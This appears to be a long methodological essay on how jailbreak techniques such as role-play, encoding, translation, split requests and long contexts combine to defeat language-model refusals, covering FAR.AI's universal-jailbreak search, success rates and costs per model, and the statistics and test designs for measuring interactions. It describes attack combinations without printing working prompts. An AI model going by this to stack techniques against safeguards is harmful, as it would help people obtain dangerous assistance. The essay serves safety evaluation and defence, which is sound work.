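Expert combinations passed about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks on either.

To save money, Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tried these on 24 new requests, and ran the full 72 on those that succeeded on at least half. The first stage rarely rejects a strong combination, since one that works on 75% of requests would pass about 97% of the time. But one that works on only 30% would still pass about 19% of the time by luck, so the later stages are needed to filter out weak combinations.

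The automated scoring makes the final counts conservative. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful answers and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. At those rates, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold.

In biology, the scoring missed a third of the successes, so even a combination that worked every time might score only 67%. This could help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Filters may also have contributed, since the providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model began to answer.

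### What a count of zero means

FAR.AI uses the results to define a *Minimal Standard* for safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably get usable help with the threats in the test. Timm and colleagues argue that failing the standard shows that a developer hasn't adopted defences that competitors already use. Passing shows less, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

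None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, but this result calls for caution because the search space is so large. Up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be as many as 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The result for the 500 expert combinations is more reassuring, because the same combinations were so effective on the other two models.

The search also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because running them against many requests would take too many resources. This omission matters for Claude Fable 5, which *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested alongside Opus 4.8, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attempts, but adaptive attacks accounted for most of the failures, and fixed ways of disguising the text had almost no effect.

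A count of zero also reflects the whole product, not just the model's training. When Timm and colleagues sent plain requests to Claude Fable 5, the provider's systems blocked all of them before the model could respond. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked most biology and cyber requests but only 0% to 20% of those in the other domains, so such a filter is unlikely to explain both models' results. The test also includes no harmless requests, so it can't reveal whether a filter blocks every question about chemistry.

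The published results date from June and July 2026, and developers have released newer models since. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers some of them. In its November 2026 reports, the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from different requests and attacks than FAR.AI's, so they don't show how either model would do on the leaderboard. They also cover both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show what the extra turns add.

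### Average lift is not an interaction

In FAR.AI's report, Timm and colleagues estimate each block's effect by taking the success rate of the random combinations that include it and subtracting the rate of those that don't. They call the difference the block's *marginal lift*. Because the blocks vary independently in the random sample, marginal lift is a fair estimate of what a block adds on average, but it doesn't show how the block works with any particular other block.

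Consider two invented blocks, A and B, each present in half of the combinations independently of the other. The table gives three possible sets of success rates:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Lift of A | Lift of B | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Blocks reinforce | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Blocks partly cancel | 0% | 15% | 15% | 20% | +10 | +10 | −10 |

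The lifts are identical in all three rows, although the interaction is zero in one, positive in another and negative in the third. If q is the share of combinations that contain B, the lift of A is

(1 − q) × (p10 − p00) + q × (p11 − p01)

This is a weighted average of A's effect without B and its effect with B. The interaction contrast is the difference between those two effects, and it can't be calculated from their average alone.

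The lift also depends on how common the partner is. In the second row, A works only with B. If B appeared in 5% of combinations instead of half, A's lift would fall from 10 points to 1, and a tester might discard A as useless. The five blocks that Timm and colleagues list as common in the random sample but absent from the expert one all had negligible or negative lift, but some could still be effective with the right partner.

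The report does contain signs of other interactions. Three of the blocks that Timm and colleagues examined raised success rates consistently across models and domains, while three others helped only in some cases. A block's effect can therefore depend on the model and the domain, much as the effects in MLCommons' benchmark depend on the hazard.

FAR.AI's individual results could probably support interaction estimates for many pairs. If two additions each appear in half of the 1,000 random combinations, about 250 combinations would fall into each of four groups: both additions, neither, only the first, and only the second. The interaction between a particular framing and a particular encoding is much harder to estimate, because with 23 request-carrying blocks and 18 choices of transformation (including none), each pair would appear only two or three times. A researcher would first have to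 group the blocks into broader categories. The estimates should also use only the first stage of testing, because the later stages include only combinations that had already done well.

### The missing single-technique results

In section 5.5 of their report, Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks "often become more effective when multiple techniques are combined" and recommend that developers test combinations. The recommendation is sensible because many combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the report doesn't show how well the same techniques worked separately.

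Its baseline appendix covers only plain requests. The team sent each of the 360 requests ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten answers was harmful. By this generous measure, Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. This gives an approximate p00, and the main experiment gives rates for combinations. The paper doesn't report p10 and p01, the rates for each block alone.

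Without them, the 385 expert combinations that worked on Grok 4.5 don't show that the blocks reinforce each other. One very strong block could account for many of these successes, with the others adding little or even interfering. Bugnot and colleagues found something similar on older models, where fictional framing usually worked better alone than in a pair.

The expert's advantage over random search also doesn't require blocks to reinforce each other. The expert favoured blocks that had worked before and left out those that seemed to do harm. That would produce stronger combinations even if each block had a fixed effect that added to the rest.

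The 75% threshold magnifies the advantage. Suppose the success rate starts at zero and each of five blocks adds 15 percentage points, with no interaction. Four blocks reach 60% and all five reach 75%, so a tester who counts universal jailbreaks would find none with four blocks or fewer and one with all five. The blocks would seem to interact in that count, even though their effects on the success rate are exactly additive.

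For a developer, the combination in this example is dangerous whether or not the blocks interact. Testing combinations can therefore be worthwhile even when every interaction contrast is zero.

Timm and colleagues also report that random and expert combinations had high success rates in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of a domain with Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that the expert exploited the weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The correlation shows that the same domains were weak under both methods, but it can't show that the same requests failed or that they failed for the same reason.

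### Searching for the worst case

Searching for the worst case and estimating effects require different data. FAR.AI asks whether someone can find a combination that works reliably, and at what cost. One confirmed success is enough to answer that, so it makes sense to drop weak combinations early and spend the remaining budget on promising ones. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

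A researcher estimating an interaction needs to measure the weak conditions as much as the strong ones. A pair of techniques that succeeds on 80% of requests could be superadditive if the techniques alone reach 5% and 10%, or subadditive if they reach 70% and 60%. Someone searching only for a successful pair has no reason to measure each technique precisely after finding one.

A large interaction can also occur far below the threshold that a search uses. If two techniques each succeed on 0% of requests alone and 20% together, the contrast is 20 points, but the pair falls far short of a universal jailbreak. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore not evidence that techniques fail to reinforce each other on those models.

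Selection also inflates success rates. If a researcher picks the most successful of 1,000 combinations and reports its success rate from the same test, part of that rate will be luck. Timm and colleagues reduce this bias by testing the combinations that passed the earlier stages on more requests. Their final set of 72 requests appears to include the 32 from those stages, so a small part of the bias probably remains. Researchers who estimate effects avoid it by fixing the conditions in advance and reporting all of them.

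### The case for each design

Someone choosing between models needs results they can compare. MLCommons provides these by giving all eight models the same requests and techniques and scoring the answers under a standard it also uses for a separate safety benchmark. A developer can use the labels to see which kind of technique to work on. Keeping the techniques secret makes it harder to train a model to pass the test without making it safer.

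The design also requires relatively few prompts. If every technique is applied to every request, a model has to answer 264 plain prompts and 2,904 rewritten ones. Adding all 55 pairs of the eleven techniques would require another 14,520 prompts, or more if each pair were tested in both orders. FAR.AI's first stage used 60,000 prompts per model.

The average gap fell from 19.8 points in an earlier version of MLCommons' benchmark to 7.57, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, techniques and judge all changed.

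The argument for FAR.AI's design is that determined users can combine several techniques, try again after a refusal and move to another model if the first keeps refusing. A model can score well on average against single techniques even if some combination defeats it almost every time. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had a gap of only 3.3 points in MLCommons' benchmark but lost 63 points of safety when Fu and colleagues combined split requests with long texts. The two tests used different requests and scoring rules, but a developer who had seen only the first result would have had little reason to expect the second.

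FAR.AI could add the missing comparison by running each of the 67 blocks separately on the 40 requests from the first stage. This would take 2,680 prompts per model, less than 5% of the number that stage already used.

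## Why combinations reinforce or cancel, and what independent axes can mean

Ten studies come close to measuring an interaction in refusals. The five at the top of the table tested all four conditions (neither shift, each shift alone, and both together) on matched requests. The table omits MLCommons, which publishes no results for combinations, and FAR.AI, which publishes none for single techniques.

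| Study | Shifts combined | Models | Direction | Scale | Four matched cells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Encoded request, encoded answer | GPT-4, Claude v1.3 | Superadditive | Points | Yes, 32 requests |
| Fu and colleagues | Split request, long context | 15, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 | Superadditive on 8, subadditive on 3, unclear on 4 | Points | Yes, 100 requests |
| Deng and colleagues | Role-play, translated request | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Additive on ChatGPT, weakly superadditive on GPT-4 | Points; subadditive in log-odds | Yes, 315 requests |
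| *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* | Attack prompt, language | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Superadditive where the attack was weak in English, subadditive where it was strong | Points | Yes, 200 requests |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Persuasion, Indian language | Gemma3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Subadditive on the first two, roughly additive on Qwen3-8B | Points | Yes, 300 requests |
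| Singhania and colleagues | Language, extra turns | Six from 2024, including Mistral Large 2 | Superadditive | Points; close to multiplicative in three languages | Only the opening messages match |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Encoded answer, several messages | Eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | Near zero | Points | No plain requests in any cell |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Translation, conversation | Seven, including GPT-4o | Subadditive at face value | Points | No, different requests |
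| Addagada | Structured format, answer language | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Subadditive in 10 of 12 comparisons | Points, as a bound | No, one cell missing |
| Bugnot and colleagues | Two rewritings of the request | deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo | Mostly no gain | Against the better single shift | No plain rate, unequal sets of requests |

The interaction differs in sign across the five matched studies, even though all their results can be expressed in percentage points, so poor matching can't be the whole explanation. Most superadditive results come from models on which at least one single shift had little effect, while most subadditive results come from models on which one shift alone had already removed most refusals.

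The last row uses a weaker comparison than the others, and robotics research has a counterpart to it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, takes the success rate under all disturbances together and subtracts the lowest rate under any single one. It warns that a negative difference doesn't establish an interaction. Two disturbances that each leave 80% of runs successful, and that cause failures independently, would together leave 64%. Some of the benchmark's combinations left only 9.2% to 12.9%, although each disturbance alone left at least 69.6%. Even three independent disturbances that each left 69.6% would together leave about 34%.

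### Too little room, or a shared safeguard

A subadditive result may only mean that the single shifts left few refusals to remove. A tester can check this by making both shifts milder. If too few refusals were left, the contrast should then move towards zero or above.

In Fu and colleagues' results, the contrast for Gemini-3-flash was −41 points with four fragments and 64,000 tokens of added text. With milder shifts of two fragments and 16,000 tokens, the violation rate rose by 67 and 28 points separately and by 97 together, so the contrast was +2. Lack of room on the scale therefore explains this model's result well, but it doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-next-80b-thinking. There the milder shifts raised the violation rate by 43 and 0 points separately but by only 33 together, with more than half the scale still free.

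Two shifts may also weaken the same safeguard. If either shift alone defeats it completely, adding the other has no further effect. If the safeguard weakens by degrees, the interaction can be positive or negative.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) shows why. The researchers studied refusals of survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, that controls refusal. They then added or removed this signal in six evenly spaced amounts. From the least signal to the most, the model refused 0%, 0%, 15%, 15%, 70% and 100% of the questions.

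Suppose that translation and role-play each weakened this signal by one step. A model that started at 100% refusal would refuse 70% of questions after either shift alone and 15% after both. The combined loss is 85 points, more than the 60 expected from adding the separate losses, so the shifts reinforce each other. A model that started at 70% would refuse 15% after either shift alone or both together, a combined loss of 55 points instead of the expected 110. With 20 questions per setting, the figures are rough, but equal steps in the signal clearly don't produce equal steps in refusal.

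The superadditive results in Fu and colleagues' experiment are consistent with a shared safeguard that weakens gradually. Splitting a request and burying it in text both seem to make the harm harder to recognise, and a single general instruction to look for harm restored most refusals on GPT-oss-20b. If the safeguard is shared, strengthening it should reduce the effect of each shift alone and of the two combined.

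Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-trained versions of a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both raised safety on stated requests from 72% to 100%. Safety on split requests also rose, but unevenly, from 34% to 82% with one version and to 55% with the other. Some of the gain came from general caution, since refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% in the two versions.

### Separate safeguards

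When each shift defeats a different safeguard and either safeguard alone would have stopped the request, their combined effect can be far larger than the sum of their separate effects. The closest match among the measured cases is Claude v1.3 in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where neither encoding did much without the other. One safeguard might depend on reading the request and the other on the words of the answer as the model writes them, but the counts can't confirm this.

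A developer who can switch safeguards off could test why encoding the request and encoding the answer interact. If encoding the request works by defeating one particular safeguard, switching that safeguard off should have the same effect. Encoding only the answer should then produce as many violations as encoding both. If both shifts work by defeating the same single safeguard, neither should increase violations further once it is off.

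In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a combination against a defence that resisted each of its parts separately. The combination's success rate was 9 to 68 times the sum of the parts' individual success rates.

### Confusion, erased changes and suspicion

A combination can also fail because the model can't follow the prompt or can't write a useful answer. This may be why ChatGPT's violation rate fell when Deng and colleagues translated the role-play text as well as the request. *IndicSafeEval* reports a similar case in Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English. The model gave harmful answers to 68.3% of persuasive requests in Hindi but only 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Measuring an interaction would also require the rates for plain requests, but these figures suggest that a model's skill in a language limits how harmful its answers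 can be.

Harmless requests under the same two shifts can reveal this if the tester scores whether the answers are correct, not just whether the model refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful from harmless requests to some degree. But a garbled answer to a harmless request also counts as "not refused", so the 9.8% figure doesn't show how many of the answers were useful.

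If one change erases the other, as often happened in Bugnot and colleagues' experiment, the tester can see the fault in the prompt before any model answers it. Restoring the missing change should bring back its effect.

Some combinations keep both changes and remain readable, yet produce fewer violations than one change alone, possibly because the combination itself looks like an attack. In Bugnot and colleagues' results, adding a second rewriting after false premises raised the violation rate above that of false premises alone in seven of eleven cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo, two on deepseek-chat and one on GPT-4 Turbo. The false premises usually survived the second rewriting, so their removal is unlikely to explain most of the cases where the rate did not rise. GPT-4 Turbo may have been better at recognising prompts that combine several tricks, although some of the second rewritings may have made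 the request harder to follow.

Harmless requests also help distinguish suspicion from confusion, because a suspicious model refuses them, while a confused one gives wrong or irrelevant answers. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that a framing can provoke refusals even when the task is harmless. They gave 16 open-weight models classification tasks, sometimes asking them to answer from the point of view of a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability. Adding such a persona raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate from 0% to 17% when it rated how offensive a text was.

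Maple and colleagues don't yet know which explanation is right for the models that became safer when MLCommons rewrote the requests. They plan to investigate in the next release of the benchmark, with a better judge and more human-labelled answers.

Several causes can operate at once and offset each other, so a contrast near zero doesn't show that none were present. In Gibbs and colleagues' results, for example, confusion may have hidden some reinforcement.

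### Four claims about independence

A researcher who calls two axes independent may mean that their categories don't overlap, which can be checked from definitions and examples. The usual encoding test doesn't meet this standard, because it adds instructions as well as changing the characters. Maple and colleagues' scheme meets it for techniques by giving each one a single label. Their techniques and hazards are also separate categories, yet the effect of rewriting a request depended strongly on the hazard, so separate categories don't guarantee separate effects. Two shifts in the same category can still have separate effects. For example, two role-play framings could work on different requests, so that their effects add exactly.

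The researcher may instead mean that the effects add on a stated scale. Testing this requires all four cells, and the answer can change with the scale. Additivity is weak evidence about individual requests. Suppose that each of two shifts draws violations on the same 20 of 100 requests, that plain requests draw none, and that the combination draws 40. The effects add in percentage points, but every request that draws a violation under one shift also draws one under the other. Additive effects don't imply separate causes either. A single safeguard would produce them if each added shift lowered its catch rate by 10 percentage points.

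In a third sense, two axes are independent if failure under one shift doesn't predict failure under the other on the same request. Testing this requires the outcome for each request under each single shift. For two shifts, Sawada and Kasahara's overlap measure D is zero if failures are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide. In their robot tests, which used six disturbances, D was positive for at least five of the six policies.

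The closest evidence on refusals compares languages rather than axes. With a role-play framing, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to an average of 41% of requests per language, and to 79% of requests in at least one of the nine languages. If failures were independent across languages, the second figure would be at least 99%. The same requests therefore tended to fail in several languages, but the overlap was far from complete.

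Even if the failures under two shifts are unrelated, the combined rate is still unknown, because D is calculated without the combined cell. Suppose each shift alone produces violations on 20 of 100 requests, with 4 requests in common, as chance predicts. The combination could produce 36 violations, none, or 100. Sawada and Kasahara found many changes of this kind when they combined disturbances. Difficult starting layouts don't explain these changes, because the rates of change stayed nearly the same in almost all conditions when they kept only the cases that succeeded without any disturbance.

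Finally, the researcher may mean that the shifts have distinct causes inside the model. Behaviour alone can't establish this, but Aziz and colleagues offer some evidence about the language axis. They used ten high-resource languages to derive a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero on Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% on the other two models.

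The same direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in most low-resource languages. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher on it than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower overall, and strengthening the signal restored many of the missing refusals. Translation therefore seems to weaken, but not eliminate, a signal that the model also uses in English. The model still failed to refuse some requests after the signal was strengthened, so the weaker signal can't be the only cause.

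Aziz and colleagues didn't test role-play or encoding. To compare causes, they would have to measure the same score under a framing, a translation and both together. If the framing also lowered the score, the two axes would share at least part of their cause. If the score stayed high but strengthening it no longer restored refusals, the framing would probably act at a later point.

Even when two shifts have clearly distinct causes, their effects may not add. Weakening two separate filters in series, for example, can produce a large interaction in percentage points. The failures can also be related, because a mildly harmful request may get past every safeguard more easily than a serious one. Nor do unrelated failures prove that the causes are distinct, since two shifts that weaken the same safeguard can cause failures on unrelated sets of requests if chance largely decides which requests get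 past it.

### "Independently significant" in a regression

Some papers support a claim of independence with a logistic regression. For two shifts, the usual model is

log-odds of refusal = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a shift is present and 0 when it is absent. If b₁ and b₂ both differ clearly from zero, each factor is associated with refusal when the other is held fixed. Researchers often call such factors "independently significant". The model has only these *main effects*, so it assumes that the effects add in log-odds. To test that assumption, a researcher has to add an interaction term, b₃x₁x₂, and see whether b₃ differs from zero.

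Zahraei and colleagues use the phrase independent axes for three factors: how sensitive a question is, how the prompt frames it and which country it concerns. They tested 26 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of OLMo 3. Their regression table has one coefficient each for sensitive questions, for framing and for a country in the region, and no interaction terms. A sensitive question multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.85 compared with a benign one. The observer framing, which asks how an average citizen would answer, multiplies them by 0.45 compared with the persona framing, which asks the model to be a citizen. Without interaction terms, the regression uses the same multiplier for each factor regardless of the other two, even if the factor's effect varies in the data.

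Elsewhere in the paper, Zahraei and colleagues report that the observer framing lowers refusals on sensitive questions and barely changes them on others, which is an interaction between two of the regression's factors. Even without an interaction in log-odds, the fitted model implies one in percentage points. For a country in the region, a sensitive question raises the predicted refusal rate from 31% to 45% under the persona framing, but from 17% to 27% under the observer framing.

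The regression also leaves out language, which seems to interact with framing. These are the average refusal rates for sensitive questions:

| | English | Local language | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | 24.1% | 16.2% | × 0.61 |
| Observer framing | 17.6% | 16.4% | × 0.92 |

Changing the language lowered refusals by 7.9 points under one framing and by 1.2 points under the observer framing. The paper's text describes the observer result as a rise, but its tables show a fall. Averaging over models can distort a comparison of odds, so a proper test would fit the interaction while allowing for differences between models. There are also only 29 sensitive questions, so a test that treats thousands of answers to them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

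Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a similar regression to refusals of harmless tasks, with persona, task, wording and model as predictors, and describe no interaction terms. In offensiveness rating, adding a persona raised refusals from 75.0% to 87.4% on Llama2-13B and from 0.03% to 13.2% on Gemma2-9B. These rises are almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of refusal rose by a factor of 2.3 on Llama2-13B and several hundred on Gemma2-9B, though the exact size of the second factor depends on a rate very close to zero. A regression that only adds effects in log-odds would give the persona the same odds multiplier on both models.

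The ranking of personas changes between language models too. Most of the older Llama models refused most often when the persona was Black or white, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often when the persona was non-binary or transgender. A statistical model with only main effects must rank the personas identically for every language model, so it can't represent this result on any scale.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also rank the four factors by a sensitivity index, with the choice of model first and the wording last. The index measures each factor's effect averaged over the others, so a persona that raised refusals on one task and lowered them equally on another could score zero.

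Wei and colleagues' GPT-4 counts show how little a main-effects regression may reveal. The four cells had 1, 3, 2 and 11 violations out of 32, and the effect of the combined shift exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 22 percentage points. In a main-effects regression fitted to all four cells, with the answers treated as independent, both shifts are significant (p ≈ 0.007 for the encoded request and 0.02 for the encoded answer). The regression predicts 10.6 violations under both shifts, close to the actual 11.

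The regression used all four cells to choose its coefficients, including the combined one, so this close fit doesn't show that the single-shift results predicted the combination. If the effects add in log-odds, the other three cells alone predict only 5.6 violations in the combined cell. Adding the interaction term gives b₃ = 0.9 with a standard error of 1.4, so 32 requests per cell are too few to tell whether the effects do add in log-odds.

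## Choosing which combinations to test

Those counts cover one pair of shifts, and a tester often has many pairs to consider. In a running example, there are six axes, each either off or on: translating the request, role-play, encoding, a long conversation, splitting the request into fragments, and demanding the answer in another language. They form 15 pairs and 64 possible conditions. A tester could run all 64 or choose a smaller set:

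| Design | Conditions | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array | 6 | Whether any violations occur, with every pair of settings present at least once |
| One axis at a time | 7 | The effect of each shift alone |
| All singles and pairs | 22 | Also the interaction of each pair, with the other four shifts off |
| Half fraction | 32 | The average effect of each shift and each pair's average interaction, if more complex interactions are negligible |
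| Full crossed design | 64 | Every effect and interaction, including those among three or more shifts |

### From 7 conditions to 64

The 7 conditions are the plain request and the six single shifts. Adding the 15 pairs makes 22 conditions, enough to fill in a four-cell table for each pair. The full crossed design repeats each table under all 16 settings of the other four axes, so it could show, for example, that translation and role-play reinforce each other only in long conversations.

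A *half fraction* keeps 32 of the 64 conditions, chosen by a rule such as keeping every condition with an even number of shifts: the plain request, the 15 pairs, the 15 sets of four and all six together. To estimate the interaction between translation and role-play, the tester sorts the 32 conditions into four groups of eight (neither shift, translation without role-play, role-play without translation, and both), averages the violation rates in each group and applies the usual formula.

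Testing only half of the conditions makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. In the tested half, an even number of the other four shifts is on when translation and role-play are both on or both off, and an odd number is on when only one of the two is on. An interaction among those four shifts would therefore look like one between translation and role-play. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the usual justification for ignoring this, the *sparsity of effects* principle, which holds that complex interactions are mostly unimportant.

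A quarter fraction, with 16 conditions, reduces testing further, but its results can't separate some pairwise interactions from each other. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a software manual, recommends a design that keeps these interactions separate if the experimenter has the resources for one, and follow-up runs to separate them if not.

The sparsity principle is questionable for refusals. Once three or four shifts have pushed the violation rate near its ceiling, further shifts can add little, which alone creates complex interactions when effects are measured in percentage points. The half fraction also measures something slightly different from the 22-condition design. It averages each pair's interaction over conditions in which, typically, two of the other four shifts are also on. Many of the prompts in those conditions may be unreadable, which is why FAR.AI allows only one text transformation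 per prompt.

### Six tests that include every pair

A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every pair of axes takes every pair of settings at least once. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the minimum size for on/off settings. With N tests, the largest number of axes is the number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1. Five tests can cover four axes, and six can cover up to ten. This array covers the six in the example:

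| Test | Translation | Role-play | Encoding | Long conversation | Splitting | Answer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | on | off | off | on | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | off | off | off | off |

The array follows three rules that Serra and colleagues describe. Every column has three settings on and three off, no two columns are the same, and no column is the exact opposite of another. Finding the smallest array is much harder when some combinations are impossible, for example because an encoding doesn't work with a language's script.

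The array can reveal a failure but can't estimate an interaction. If test 2 produces violations, the cause could be any of its three shifts, any pair of them or all three together. Six results aren't enough to separate the six single effects from the plain rate. Some pairs are also poorly tested. Translation and a change of answer language occur together only in test 1, alongside four other shifts, so if the model can't read that prompt, the pair is effectively untested.

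### What software testing found

Covering arrays are popular in software testing because most software failures depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. About two thirds of the failures depended on only one condition, such as a particular input value, and 93% depended on at most two.

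*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, compares failures across several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Depending on the software, single conditions triggered 17% to 68% of failures, and one or two conditions triggered 53% to 97%. No failure needed more than six conditions. The guide warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern, in which most failures involve only a few conditions, the *interaction rule*. It notes that even testing combinations of four to six conditions doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

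The rule may not hold for language models. The argument in the 2004 paper applies only to software whose inputs take a small number of values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Role-play can take many forms, and a model's behaviour in a long conversation can depend on the sequence of earlier turns.

Testing is also harder because a model's answers can vary randomly. A typical software fault appears whenever its conditions are met, so one test under those conditions reveals it. If a pair of shifts draws a violation 10% of the time, a single test misses it 90% of the time, and the tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It is also hard to define how many conditions a failure needs when a model sometimes answers even the plain request.

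The NIST figures are shares of reported failures, but someone seeking a harmful answer needs only one failure that the developer hasn't fixed. The NIST guide suggests that as developers remove simple faults, the remaining ones may involve more conditions. The same could happen when developers train a model against single shifts. But failures that matter to attackers can be simple. Of 3,045 reported flaws that could let someone knock a system offline, 93% needed only one condition. The software results support starting with single shifts and pairs, but they don't rule out failures that need three or more shifts.

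In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested whether four AI models answered questions about images correctly, not whether they refused. They altered the images in 20 ways and the wording of the questions in 20 ways, then ran all 400 combinations. On the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of the questions that had passed every single-change test failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average failure rate would have hidden the problem. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran those tests.

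Part of this gap may reflect the number of tests, since each question had 400 chances to fail under a combination and only 40 under a single change. Some borderline questions might have failed under a single change too if Wan and Wang had tried another 360.

In this experiment, with 25 combined tests per question, covering arrays found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions on the two Qwen models, while testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%. But strong changes can't replace mild ones, because 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed all 25 of the strongest combinations still failed under a milder one.

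### How many requests an interaction needs

The interaction contrast combines four rates and picks up the random error in each. A rate near 50% from n answers has a variance of 0.25/n. If each cell uses different requests, the four variances add up to 1/n, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√n:

| Answers per cell | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±36 |
| 100 | ±20 |
| 400 | ±10 |
| 1,540 | ±5 |

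The margin is smaller when the rates are near 0% or 100%. With all four rates near 5%, for instance, 100 answers per cell give a margin of about ±9 points.

Using the same requests in all four cells can also shrink the margin of error. Some requests draw harmful answers more easily than others in every condition, and much of that difference cancels because the contrast adds two cells and subtracts two. If the answers to a request have a correlation of r between every pair of cells, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − r).

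*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra et al., 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.45 between answers to the same harmful request under different conditions. With that correlation, the margin of error for 100 requests falls from 20 points to 15. A margin of 5 points takes about 850 requests instead of 1,540, which is still more than the 520 in AdvBench. The correlation differs between tests, so a tester should calculate the contrast for each request and base the margin on how much those contrasts vary.

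Interactions are often smaller than the effects of the shifts themselves, which makes them much harder to measure. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic. If role-play adds 15 points to the violation rate in English and 25 in isiZulu, its average effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10. In a balanced design, the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. Because the interaction is also half the size here, measuring it equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many answers. With rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detection requires about 49 answers per cell for the average effect and about 784 for the interaction.

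A test with only 49 per cell would detect that interaction about 10% of the time. When it did, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average. A significant interaction in a small study may therefore be real but much smaller than reported.

The factor of 16 depends on the sizes of the effects. If role-play added 40 points in isiZulu and nothing in English, the interaction would be twice role-play's average effect, and detecting either would require the same sample size. Some measured interactions in refusals are also large. On GPT-oss-120b, for example, 100 requests were more than enough to detect the interaction between split requests and long contexts.

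Precision depends on the design as well as the number of answers. With 6,400 answers, the 22-condition design has about 290 per condition and a margin of 11.5 points for each pair. The half fraction has 200 per condition, but its margin is 4.9 points because each of a pair's four groups contains eight conditions, or 1,600 answers. The full crossed design has the same margin, so the half fraction doesn't reduce the number of answers needed for a given precision, but it halves the number of kinds of prompt to prepare. The half fraction and the full design both gain precision by averaging over the other axes, so neither measures a pair on its own with a 4.9-point margin.

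### Evaluation cues in Indic languages

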